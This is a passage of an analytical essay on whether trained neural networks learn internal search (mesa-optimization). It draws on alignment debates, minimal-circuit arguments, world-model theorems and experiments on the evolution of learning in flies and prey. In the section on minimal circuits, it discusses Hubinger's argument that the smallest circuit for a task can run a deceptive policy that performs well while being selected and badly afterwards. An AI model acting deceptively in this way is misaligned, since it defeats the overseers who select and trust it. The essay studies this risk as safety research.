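John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Vendrov was thinking of the least efficient kind of search. Wentworth defined a general search as any process that accepts a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing actions and evaluating their consequences is a very inefficient way to do this. He gave two reasons to expect a more efficient method in trained networks.

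There are general methods for producing heuristics. One is to drop some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze without walls, for example, the best route is a straight line to the goal. The length of that line is a useful guide to which corridors to explore first in the real maze. The same method works for many other problems, so a search can be both general and reasonably fast.

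His other reason is that search is recursive. If the only way to the goal is through a gate, reaching the gate is a smaller maze problem, and a program can solve it with the same routine. One copy of the routine is enough if it accepts any destination. This favours a search that can take on new goals over one with a single goal built in.

Vendrov was not convinced that this was still search. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses such heuristics, typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems. People solve hard problems by evaluating perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relying on abstractions and analogies, which he didn't consider very search-like. At the other extreme from A*, Gauss-Jordan elimination solves simultaneous equations directly, without trying any candidates. Wentworth maintained that the arguments for learned optimizers concern general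 problem solving, regardless of how the program does it.

This dispute is partly about what the word "optimizer" means. A program that never compares options isn't an optimizer by the 2019 definition, so some of what Wentworth expects to find would not count. He answers the objection about computing time well, since heuristics can make search take far less computation than Vendrov's examples suggest. But he still has to explain why gradient descent would produce one compact routine rather than many special-purpose rules. His explanation is compression, and Vendrov's main objection was that gradient descent may not favor compression very much.

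The outcome could also lie between the two. Another commenter expected networks to learn a great many heuristics and a much more efficient search that uses them. Vendrov accepted that search is a matter of degree, but he would not call a network very search-like if, for example, it internally ran five steps of gradient descent from a starting point that training had already made nearly right, because the search would do only a tiny part of the optimization.

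### Does the smallest circuit search?

A Boolean circuit is a set of simple logic gates wired together without loops. Each gate operates once, so the number of gates measures both the circuit's size and how much computation it does. Searching for the smallest circuit that solves a problem therefore selects for little computation, whereas Solomonoff induction selects for short code.

Christiano conjectured in 2018, in *Open question*, that the smallest circuit for a problem never contains a daemon. He thought the daemons in Solomonoff induction came from "too much compute". One intuition was that a daemon's reasoning about whether to predict well is wasted work. Another was that if the daemon does useful work on the problem, the part that does this work is already a smaller circuit inside the larger one.

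He found this hard to prove. The natural proof would take any circuit containing a daemon and show how to build a smaller one that does the same job. But the daemon may be scrambled by cryptography, in which case no efficient procedure can extract the useful part. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to construct it.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the conjecture fails if certain tasks exist. His argument is a reduction, which turns a question about one problem into a question about another:

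1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score first searches for a good policy and then runs it. "Classify this image, given this training data" might be such a task.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, one that performs well while something is selecting it and badly afterwards.
3. Merge all the tasks into one. Each run starts in one of the original tasks, offers only the actions of that task, and never crosses into another.
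4. The average score on the merged task is the same as the average over the original set. The same circuits therefore qualify, and the smallest of them is the same circuit as before.
5. When a run starts in the task from step 2, this circuit finds and runs the deceptive policy. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

Hubinger's underlying idea is that the fastest search does not necessarily find the fastest policy. Selecting for a small circuit removes wasted work from the search, but the search may select policies by a different standard, such as simplicity.

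The argument that learned optimizers appear at all depends entirely on step 1, which the proof doesn't establish. One commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't use step 1 either. The merging still works if one deletes the search and replaces "deceptive" with any other property. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit has it too. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and said that the search was there to make its assumptions plausible.

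Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that they were. "Why not just directly hardcode the policy?" he asked. People use machine learning to recognize images because they don't know how to write the direct program, but it would run faster if someone could find it. The reasoning that rules out deception in the smallest circuit should also rule out search, leaving only the search's result. If there are several tasks, the circuit could identify the task and then run the best policy for it.

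Hubinger had anticipated one form of this objection, in which the circuit is a huge lookup table. He conceded that the search would probably select a table at first. But a table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm does a constant amount of work per task, so the search should eventually favor the algorithm. Tables are especially inefficient as circuits, because every entry needs gates whether or not the current input uses it, and a table for 30-bit inputs has over a billion entries.

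Hubinger gave the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, roughly a curve with a single valley. There are infinitely many such functions, and he would be surprised if anything were much faster than a procedure like gradient descent. Shah agreed that a lookup table could not do this, but he still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics, because general-purpose optimization is inefficient when the inputs have any reasonable structure. He saw learning during the run as a fallback for when one doesn't know enough to write those heuristics from the start.

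Two convex functions show how both sides of the exchange can be right. The minimum of the parabola ax² + bx + c is at −b/2a, so a circuit for parabolas needs one division and no search. For e^x + x², there is no comparably simple formula. A circuit can instead check the slope at the middle of an interval, discard the half that can't contain the minimum, and repeat. Twenty rounds narrow the position to about a millionth of the original interval. Search is more efficient for a broad family of functions, while a formula is better for a narrow family with the right structure. Nobody in the exchange proved which situation is typical of the tasks people give AI systems.

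### Does gradient descent favour short programs?

Gradient descent doesn't search for the smallest circuit either. It adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed. Vendrov thought it selects for a small *norm*, a measure of the overall size of the weights, and pointed to a proof of this for a simple kind of classifier. A small norm is very different from a short description. A million different weights close to zero have a small norm but take a lot of text to write down, while a single weight of 1,000 has a large norm but takes only one line.

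A commenter defended the compression argument on other grounds. Training starts from random weights and selects networks by their behaviour. If more settings of the weights produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, training will tend to produce simple behaviour, even though gradient descent never measures program length.

A single artificial neuron with one yes-or-no input shows how this can happen. The neuron outputs yes if b + wx is positive, where x is the input (0 or 1) and b and w are its weights. It can compute four functions: always yes, always no, copy the input, or reverse it. If someone draws b and w at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, each constant function comes up three-eighths of the time, while copying and reversing each come up one-eighth of the time. The constants are more common because w can change the answer only if it has the opposite sign to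 b and a larger magnitude.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found the same tendency in deep networks in 2018. According to the summary in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024), they gave untrained networks random weights and found that the networks were biased towards computing simple Boolean functions (functions from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output). They argued that networks generalize well because of this bias and because real-world data is also highly structured. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) likewise attributes the success of deep networks to a built-in preference for simple functions combined with structured data. But *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that this preference probably makes generalization worse when the data is closer to random.

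How far this extends beyond such experiments is unclear. Vendrov gave a counterexample in which the model is a square grid of numbers that transforms its input. Some grids produce simpler behaviour by discarding information, and each of these behaviours takes up more of the space of possible grids than any single behaviour that keeps all the information. But a random grid almost certainly discards nothing, and its behaviour usually has no description shorter than the grid itself, so the pressure towards short descriptions in this model is infinitesimal.

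Even if trained networks favour simple functions, they may not favour short programs, as the compression argument requires. A simple function is not necessarily a short program, for two reasons.

A function is a relation between inputs and outputs, so if a map reader and a set of rules always make the same moves, they compute the same function. A preference among functions therefore doesn't favor either one. Which one results depends on how many settings of the weights produce each mechanism, and experiments that record only inputs and outputs don't measure that number.

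A network may also be unable to run the short program. Muller's chess endgame generator is short, but it has to work backwards through a huge table before answering, which a network with 50 serial steps can't do. Loops cause a similar difficulty. A programmer can repeat an instruction a thousand times by adding one line, but a network without recurrence needs a separate layer for each repetition, and normally separate weights. A search that is short as code may therefore require a large network. Designs that use the same weights in several places need fewer separate weights, and Christiano cited such sharing when he wrote that almost all realistic learning procedures have a strong bias towards simplicity.

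The opposite mismatch is also possible, since short programs can behave in very complicated ways. Vendrov mentioned the 3n+1 procedure, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a function, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as how far a standard compressor can shrink the list of outputs. By that measure, a short program with erratic outputs looks complex.

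The evidence on simplicity bias therefore gives good support to the idea that networks tend to learn general patterns rather than arbitrary lists of answers, but much weaker support to the idea that they tend to learn a search rather than a set of good heuristics, since a search and a set of heuristics can both produce a simple function.

### Half a search

Even if a search would be the best use of a network's weights, training may never produce one. Gradient descent moves only by small improvements, so if part of a mechanism doesn't affect the score yet, there is no gradient to follow toward building it. Levin search avoids this problem because it tries whole programs, including those whose parts would be useless separately.

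To search a maze, a network has to predict where each move leads, rate the resulting squares, and compare the ratings. Making the predictions doesn't help it solve more mazes if nothing uses them. Suppose a search needs five parts, and a random change has one chance in 1,000 of producing any given part. If each part improves the score by itself, the base optimizer can keep it and look for the next, so it needs about 5,000 attempts. If the score improves only when all five appear together, it needs about 10^15. This calculation fits evolution better than gradient descent, which doesn't make random changes, but both have trouble when partial progress doesn't improve the score.

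The parts may well be useful separately, however. A network that rates squares by their distance from the goal already has a decent heuristic. If it compares the ratings of the neighbouring squares and moves to the best one, it is searching one move deep, and it can then extend the search to two. Each stage is a working program that scores better than the last. But at each stage, gradient descent could instead use the same weights to improve the heuristic, and it will make whichever change raises the score faster at that moment. It may therefore end up with excellent heuristics even if a deeper search would eventually have scored better.

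A participant in the discussion of Hubinger's post thought that very large networks largely avoid this problem. Researchers have found that a large network with random weights usually contains a much smaller one that performs well once the rest is cut away, perhaps after a little training. The participant took this to mean that training explores an enormous number of sub-networks in parallel, so a search might not have to grow from nothing. Hubinger thought the result shows only that cutting connections is a powerful way to train a network, because there are so many ways to cut. He didn't think it showed that all the possible sub-networks are active from the start.

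Experience with earlier tasks can also make it possible to find a program in the time available. Solomonoff proposed in 1985 that universal search should keep its solutions to old problems and let new programs call on them. Chedid explains that this makes the new program much shorter, which reduces the time needed to find it exponentially. In experiments with Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, which reuses earlier solutions in this way, universal search became 1,000 times faster, equivalent to making the program it had to find ten bits shorter. The gain depends on meeting the problems in a helpful order, so a base optimizer might find a search program after training on simpler tasks that need parts of that program, but miss it when starting with the full problem.

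## Whether capable behaviour requires search inside

The arguments so far concern what a base optimizer is likely to return. Another approach is to ask whether any program could perform well on many tasks without searching. If none could, any base optimizer strong enough to find a program that performs this well would have to return an optimizer, and it would hardly matter how gradient descent trades code length against computing time.

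### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, asked in 2019, "Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?" Roughly, a system behaves like an agent if it makes a particular outcome more likely across a range of circumstances. It has an agent's architecture if it contains a model of the world and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will reach the goal. Garrabrant didn't think either term was well defined, and *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, still calls the implication a "pre-formal conjecture".

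The first counterexample is a giant lookup table with an action for every possible sequence of observations. For any agent that runs for a limited time, some table behaves identically but contains neither a goal nor a search. Garrabrant replied that something has to fill in the table, and perhaps only an agent-like process could. He therefore allowed the agent-like architecture to be either in the program or in its history. This is a reasonable way to save the general conjecture, but it leaves open whether a trained network itself contains a search, because training already counts as a search in the network's history.

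The same loophole came up in the comments on John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). One commenter suggested a pathogen as a counterexample, since it steers a whole population towards coughing without planning anything, but added that one could say a planner must have built it. The commenter also suggested a nuclear bomb, which reliably rearranges many distant objects. The bomb is a weaker counterexample, because a city can be rubble in so many ways that the bomb hardly produces a specific outcome.

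### Ruling out the table

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) tries to exclude the lookup table by requiring more of an agent than good behaviour. In its working definition, an agent has a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the effects of candidate actions, and a representation of values that determines which outcome is preferred.

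At each step, the environment gives the policy an observation, and the policy updates its memory and returns an action. Altair imagines running every policy in every environment of some large class and discarding those that score below a threshold. Lookup tables would pass this test, so there is also a cap on each policy's description length. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations. With ten possible observations per step, that is more than 10^20 rows for 20 steps.

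The hope is that the remaining policies become more agent-like as they run for longer, as their scores approach the ideal, and as the cap on program length is lowered. No ten-line program does well at everything, so Altair keeps the cap at or above the length of a program that really is an agent.

A program search that can return an optimizing agent can also return any shorter set of heuristics that solves the same tasks, such as keeping one hand on the wall in Altair's example of mazes without loops. A more diverse class of environments is supposed to rule out such programs, but nobody has worked out how diverse it has to be.

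There is no theorem yet, and Altair points out that there isn't even a conjecture, because several of the quantities involved, including the degree of agent structure, are undefined. Some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure, or the property might be formally undecidable. Altair would find a disproof "equally exciting".

### A world model in the agent's choices

One of the weaker results on Altair's wish list was that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They were responding to a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made famous in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

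They assumed an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They assumed nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

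By a world model, Richens and colleagues meant an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They proved that the agent's policy determines such an estimate for every transition, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a maze contains a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and the observer wants to learn this figure from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent or watching it push the door. The observer asks the agent to push the door ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. When r is 6, a perfect agent bets on "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. When r is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. The switch happens at the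 median number of openings, so the observer can conclude that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes narrow this range, but the switching point is less precise if the agent is imperfect.

For an event with a 50% chance, the bound for a perfect agent is one percentage point at a depth of 5,001. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must handle goals about ten times as deep for the bound to be as tight. Rare events are much harder to recover. If an event happens once in 10,000 tries, the bound at a depth of 5,001 is two in 10,000, so the agent may not know that it happens at all.

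By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that we can learn nothing about the size of any single transition probability from an agent that looks only one step ahead, even a perfect one. To choose between two doors, such an agent only needs to know which is more likely to open, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 60% and 50% or 99% and 1%. A model becomes necessary only when goals take several steps. People often cite the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 to show that agents need models, but as Richens and colleagues noted, that theorem's "model" can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

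They also tried the extraction on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Containing a model without searching

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. It is easy to build an agent that encodes a model without planning with it, because their proof uses only a small set of goals, about n for each transition.

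An environment of the size they tested has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, so with n = 100, about 200,000 either-or bets cover them all. A table with 200,000 entries can store the right first action for each bet. The agent then only has to keep returning to the right state and repeating the action. A second table, with 400 entries, can store which way to go from each of the 20 states to each of the 20 destinations. This agent does as well as possible on every goal the proof uses, and it never compares anything while it runs. An observer could still extract an accurate world model from it.

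A much shorter program would store the 2,000 probabilities and calculate the odds of each bet. It would have a world model in the ordinary sense, but would use it only to compare two numbers. One could call that a search over two options, though it is very different from planning a route.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the gap even clearer. It extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the full state. In the second case, the proof uses an agent that places its bet and then moves entirely at random. This works because the agent eventually reaches the right state and the goals have no deadline. The only reasoning it needs is the arithmetic behind the bet. Cifuentes suspects that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized.

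The theorem's stated premise covers every goal up to depth n. Cifuentes points out that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the table couldn't store an answer for each. A compact program that handles all of them might well have to plan. But this is the compression argument again, with the usual difficulty that compact heuristics might be enough, and the theorem doesn't settle whether they are.

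The theorem may still help the compression argument indirectly. If competence at many goals forces a program to encode a model of its environment, search adds only the length of an objective and a search routine. Richens and colleagues similarly suggested that a model learned for the training tasks could support tasks the agent never trained on. But this depends on the model's form. A search routine needs a model it can query during the run, and a model that an outsider can reconstruct from 200,000 separate answers may not be available to the rest of the network. The term "world model" doesn't distinguish the two, since *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a plain action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

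### Agents that are good at only some things

Real agents are rarely competent at everything, and two papers from 2026 ask how much of the theorem survives without that assumption.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that a deterministic policy that ignores history and is less than optimal can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 at every goal depth. Suppose an agent is 10% less likely than the best possible agent to succeed at one step, and a goal requires that step 50 times. Its chance of achieving the goal is then about half a percent of the best agent's. An observer therefore can't keep tightening the estimate for such an agent by giving it deeper goals. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth.

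Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. They prove a tighter bound on the error of an agent's implied model when the agent does well on goals that isolate a transition. In their example, the bound at a depth of 100 is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the earlier bound. Their check needs a good estimate of the transition's true probability beforehand, so it is more of an audit than a way to discover the environment's rules.

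Lu and colleagues tested the check in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The experiment is good evidence that the check finds the accurate parts of a model. It doesn't show whether training would produce a planner, because these agents were built to plan, using a standard route-finding algorithm on a partly wrong model. When an agent does badly, Lu and colleagues make no claim about its model, since its planning could equally be at fault.

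*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over tasks, and also derives a need for memory. For example, an agent might face two corridors that look identical, where the door at the end is open 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. The agent can tell which corridor it is in only from the route it took. If it forgets the route, it has to make the same bet about the door in both corridors, and whichever way it bets, its success rate is on average a third below the best possible. An agent that does better than that must be keeping track of where it came from.

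The conclusion is limited to what the tasks test. Nayebi proved that perfect performance on simple yes-or-no bets doesn't generally reveal the probabilities behind them, because the agent only needs to know which outcome is more likely. To recover the probabilities, the observer has to offer the same bet against a range of known odds. More generally, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep track of a distinction that makes no difference to its tasks. If the tasks reward only good bets, the theorem can show that the agent has the information it needs to bet well, but not how it chooses its bets.

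### What could do the work instead

*Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* (Abram Demski, 2020) considers one way a network could be capable without searching. It applies Demski's earlier distinction between selection and control to learned systems. A mesa-searcher is a learned optimizer in the 2019 sense. A mesa-controller is any learned system that steers effectively towards some objective, whether or not it compares options, so the category includes mesa-searchers as well as much simpler systems.

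The 400-entry route table above is a mesa-controller if training produced it. Whatever knocks the agent off course, the table gives it an action that leads back towards its destination. This behaviour looks purposeful, and in a familiar environment it works as well as planning. But if somebody moves a wall, a program that searches an updated map can find another route at once, while the table still gives the old one until further training changes it.

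Beren Millidge described another alternative in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works on the problem in front of it, as a chess program does when it examines possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned from many earlier problems and their solutions, and it maps a new problem straight to a likely solution. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where a business spreads a large cost over many years. Similarly, training an amortized optimizer takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little.

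A network could learn mazes this way from a million drawings with the best route marked on each. It would then produce a route for a new maze in a single pass, without comparing alternatives. Its success would depend on how well the patterns in the training mazes carry over to the new one. Extra computing time wouldn't improve its answer, whereas a direct optimizer could use the time to search further. The two approaches also combine well, as in board-game programs that use learned heuristics to guide their search.

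Amortized optimization is probably the most serious alternative to learned search, because it explains how a network can do well on unfamiliar problems without searching. Vendrov's argument about fixed computing budgets also supports it. It is consistent with the world-model theorem, under which an amortized policy that achieved enough different goals would have to encode a great deal about its environment. Richens and colleagues also noted that people often generalize through quick heuristics rather than deliberate planning. The explanation is weakest for tasks where similar problems have unrelated solutions, like the hash-function game. Chess falls between these tasks and those where similar problems have similar solutions, which makes chess networks without built-in search a useful test.

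In *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Matthew Barnett asks whether search is necessary for the failures that made people worry about learned optimizers. His example is based on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. If the pad is always red in training, the network may learn a set of rules for which thruster to fire, given where the red ground is relative to the craft, and a switch that picks the right rule for each situation. If the pad is later a different colour and there is red ground elsewhere, the craft will land skilfully in the wrong place.

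By the 2019 definition, this network isn't an optimizer, because it compares no options and contains no explicit objective, although an observer would naturally say that it wants to land on red ground. Barnett thought that much more capable systems could have the same overall design, though some of their individual rules might involve search. The lander alone is weak evidence for that, because steering towards a coloured patch is a control problem that a few rules can solve. It doesn't show that rules would be enough for a task that takes long-range planning.

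In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Barnett's lander has an apparently coherent aim but does no search. The reverse also seems possible. A network could contain a search routine, with rules for when to run it, and use it for different objectives in different situations, so that the network as a whole would pursue no particular objective.

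## What biological evolution shows

Natural selection seems to be an example of a search that returned a planner nobody designed, and people who expect learned optimizers usually start from it. The arguments so far do not show that this has ever happened.

### Fitness, plants and brains

To a first approximation, natural selection scores organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness, which is how many copies of their genes they pass on through their own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. In the usual example, which Hubinger and colleagues also used, natural selection is the base optimizer and human brains are optimizers that it returned.

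Plants are not optimizers. A shoot grows towards the window because the cells on its shaded side lengthen more than the others, and it never compares directions. Natural selection among its ancestors fixed this rule long ago. A person who wants more light can think about moving the chair, opening the curtains or buying a lamp, and then choose. This is why human behaviour can be completely new in evolutionary terms. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of building computers, and also mentioned the decision not to have children, which does very badly by the base objective.

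The 2019 definition is about internal workings, so clever behaviour isn't enough to make a brain an optimizer. Recordings from rats' brains are better evidence. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the brain activity that normally represents its location can move ahead along the path. Researchers sometimes interpret this as prediction or imagination. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) describes it as part of a planning system that works largely in parallel with a habit system. Habits come from past experience and don't involve considering outcomes, so even an animal that plans relies on heuristics much of the time. The brain structures behind habits are organized in much the same way in lampreys, a very old lineage of jawless fish, so habits probably evolved before planning.

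Hubinger and colleagues offered the comparison with evolution as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and did not expect it to survive "intense scrutiny". Evolution shows that a search that moves by small improvements can reach a program that plans, which is the last of the six premises behind the argument from varied tasks and short programs. It doesn't show how often such a search reaches one.

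Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the human example at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mostly to argue about what a learned optimizer will want. Our ancestors needed calories, and natural selection gave them a liking for sweetness. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories. The example illustrates well how an objective can differ from the one that selected it, but it is not evidence about how often a search produces something with objectives.

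### When learning beats a fixed response

In the toy model from 2019, more variety makes it worthwhile to do more of the work at run time. Biologists have a similar theory about learning, and they have tested it. David Stephens, a behavioural ecologist, argued in 1991 that whether change favours learning depends on its timing. Evolution favours learning when conditions differ between generations but stay the same within a lifetime. If the environment never changes, an animal can be born with the right response, and if it changes hourly, whatever the animal learns is out of date before it can be used.

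In a simple version of the model, a fruit fly can lay its eggs on orange or pineapple, and orange is the better choice in a fraction f of generations, where f is at least one half. A fly with an inborn preference for orange is right with probability f. Each fly also has an experience early in life that points to the better fruit with probability r, so a fly that relies on experience is right with probability r. Learning does better than the inborn preference when r is greater than f.

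A fly that could weigh both sources of information would do no better. Suppose its experience suggests that pineapple is better. The probability that pineapple is better and the experience is correct is (1 − f)r, and the probability that orange is better and the experience is misleading is f(1 − r). The first is larger exactly when r exceeds f, so the fly should follow its experience only then. If experience is right 75% of the time, the fly should ignore it when orange is best in 90% of generations and follow it when orange is best in only 60%. If experience is no better than a coin toss, no amount of change between generations makes learning worthwhile.

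This adds a condition missing from the toy model, where the program can always work out which policy it needs. Variety is useful to the fly only to the extent that it can tell from experience which situation it is in.

Fruit flies breed quickly enough for researchers to watch learning evolve. In an early experiment, researchers bred eight experimental populations and eight controls. Every generation, they put 150 adults from each population in a cage, where flies in the experimental populations could learn that one of two egg-laying surfaces contained bitter quinine. The researchers then removed the quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the other surface. The experimental populations evolved faster learning and better memory, but got no better at telling the surfaces apart.

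Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested the two-number model by varying the reliability of experience and the consistency of the best action over 30 generations of flies. As the model predicts, some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014), they paired quinine with colours or with odours and varied how reliable each pairing was. After dozens of generations, the flies were better at learning whichever kind of association had been reliable for their ancestors. The review *Origins of Knowledge* treats this as evidence that a species' history determines what it learns easily. The laboratory lost its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*,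 so those flies are not available for follow-up tests.

Learning also has drawbacks. Flies bred to survive on poor food as larvae became worse at learning, although nobody had selected for that. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, objected to sorting behaviour into learned and innate, since what animals learn can affect which genes spread. Experiments with flies show that learning can speed up or slow down genetic change, depending on the circumstances. If a lesson is the same in every generation, selection for learning it quickly may eventually make it inborn, a process called the Baldwin effect. A search can therefore find a learner and later replace it with a fixed response.

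The exact role of variety is still open. According to *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, biologists generally agree that learning helps animals deal with change but still dispute which aspects of change matter. The question is harder because an animal's competitors are often learning too, and what they learn changes its environment.

These experiments are the best biological evidence that variety shifts work from the base optimizer to the individual, but not that it produces search. A fly that has learned to avoid an odour may only have a new rule linking the odour to a bitter taste, which it can follow without comparing options.

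### Where planning helps prey escape

Mugan and MacIver used simulations to study in which habitats planning would help an animal. They started from the observation that vertebrates could see about 100 times further once they moved onto land, some 380 million years ago. A fish may have about a second to respond to a predator, while a land animal that spots one from far away has time to plan.

In the simulation, a prey animal must cross a grid to safety while a predator hunts it. The trip takes at least 14 moves. A planning prey chooses each move by simulating its own possible moves and the predator's likely replies. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind AlphaZero. At the highest setting, it simulates 5,000 future states per decision, enough to look about six moves ahead. A habit-driven prey picks a complete route from a library of routes that worked before, favouring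 the more successful ones, and follows it to the end.

In open water, with 20 random starting positions for the predator, planning for 5,000 states gave no significant advantage over habit at any visual range. Planners and habit-driven prey both mostly kept to the edges. Mugan and MacIver then built 200 landscapes with obstacles, 20 at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning clearly beat habit at middling levels, where open ground alternates with cover as it does in a savanna. The best route there depended on what the predator did, and the planners hid behind obstacles and lured the predator out of the way. There was no significant difference in sparse landscapes, which again favoured the edges, or in very dense ones, which left few routes to choose from.

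This fits the earlier point that the number of different policies a task requires matters more than the number of situations it contains. The densest landscapes are detailed, but a few standard routes work in most of them. The benefit of planning also depends on good information. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to one to five cells in the landscapes with the most varied escape routes, prey that planned survived no better than habit-driven prey with long sight.

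The habit-driven prey is a weak baseline, however, because it follows its chosen route even if the predator is standing on it. The comparison includes no prey that reacts to the predator without planning, such as one that always tries to keep an obstacle between them. Part of planning's apparent advantage may therefore come from responding to feedback, which a controller also does. Comparing the planners with each other avoids this problem, because they all react to the predator. Among them, simulating more states improved survival most at the same intermediate levels of clutter. So looking further ahead does seem to help in these habitats, although nobody knows how close a good set of reactive rules would come to matching it.

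Even in the landscapes that favoured planning, the prey didn't need to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver built a hybrid that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only as it entered and crossed well-connected ones. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that always planned. The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, whereas following a habit always takes the same amount, so selection should favour animals that plan only occasionally.

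Mugan and MacIver's simulations showed where planning would help an animal that could already plan. The simulated planners had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator, and nothing evolved during the simulations. Mugan and MacIver suggested that the move to land helped planning evolve in mammals and birds, and that planning offers little advantage in encounters between predators and prey under water. Octopuses are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this account, because they live under water but use tools and have large nervous systems.

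### A small genome and a large brain

As Vendrov pointed out, natural selection also works under a limit on program length, the size of the genome. Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) compares this limit with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters of two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and naming the neuron at the other end of a connection takes about 37 bits. A list of all the connections would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* uses a much more cautious estimate of one bit for each of 10^14 connections, which is still about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

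The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could store a list of the connections between its 302 neurons. The list takes about 90,000 bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), and the genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome is too small to list the connections in a human brain, so it has to contain rules for building one.

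If the argument from compression is right, the genome should contain general procedures. It does, but in most animals these seem to be rules for wiring the brain. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is inborn. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the burrow of its biological parents. The genome can produce such behaviour without listing every connection, because a short rule can wire up a vast number of neurons.

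Relying on learning can also put a species at a disadvantage, because its young take longer to become competent. Zador compares a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is therefore worth the delay only if it leads to better adult performance.

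But a short rule can also specify an optimizer. One of Zador's examples of a simple wiring rule is to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best. This rule is short because it specifies only the search, which then finds the network. A limit on length rules out a full list of connections, but it allows both compact instincts and a compact learner.

Shuvaev and colleagues tried to reproduce the bottleneck in artificial networks. They used a small "genomic" network that takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate all the weights of a much larger network. They trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the test with handwritten digits. They measured how well the rebuilt network performed before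 any further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score after full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
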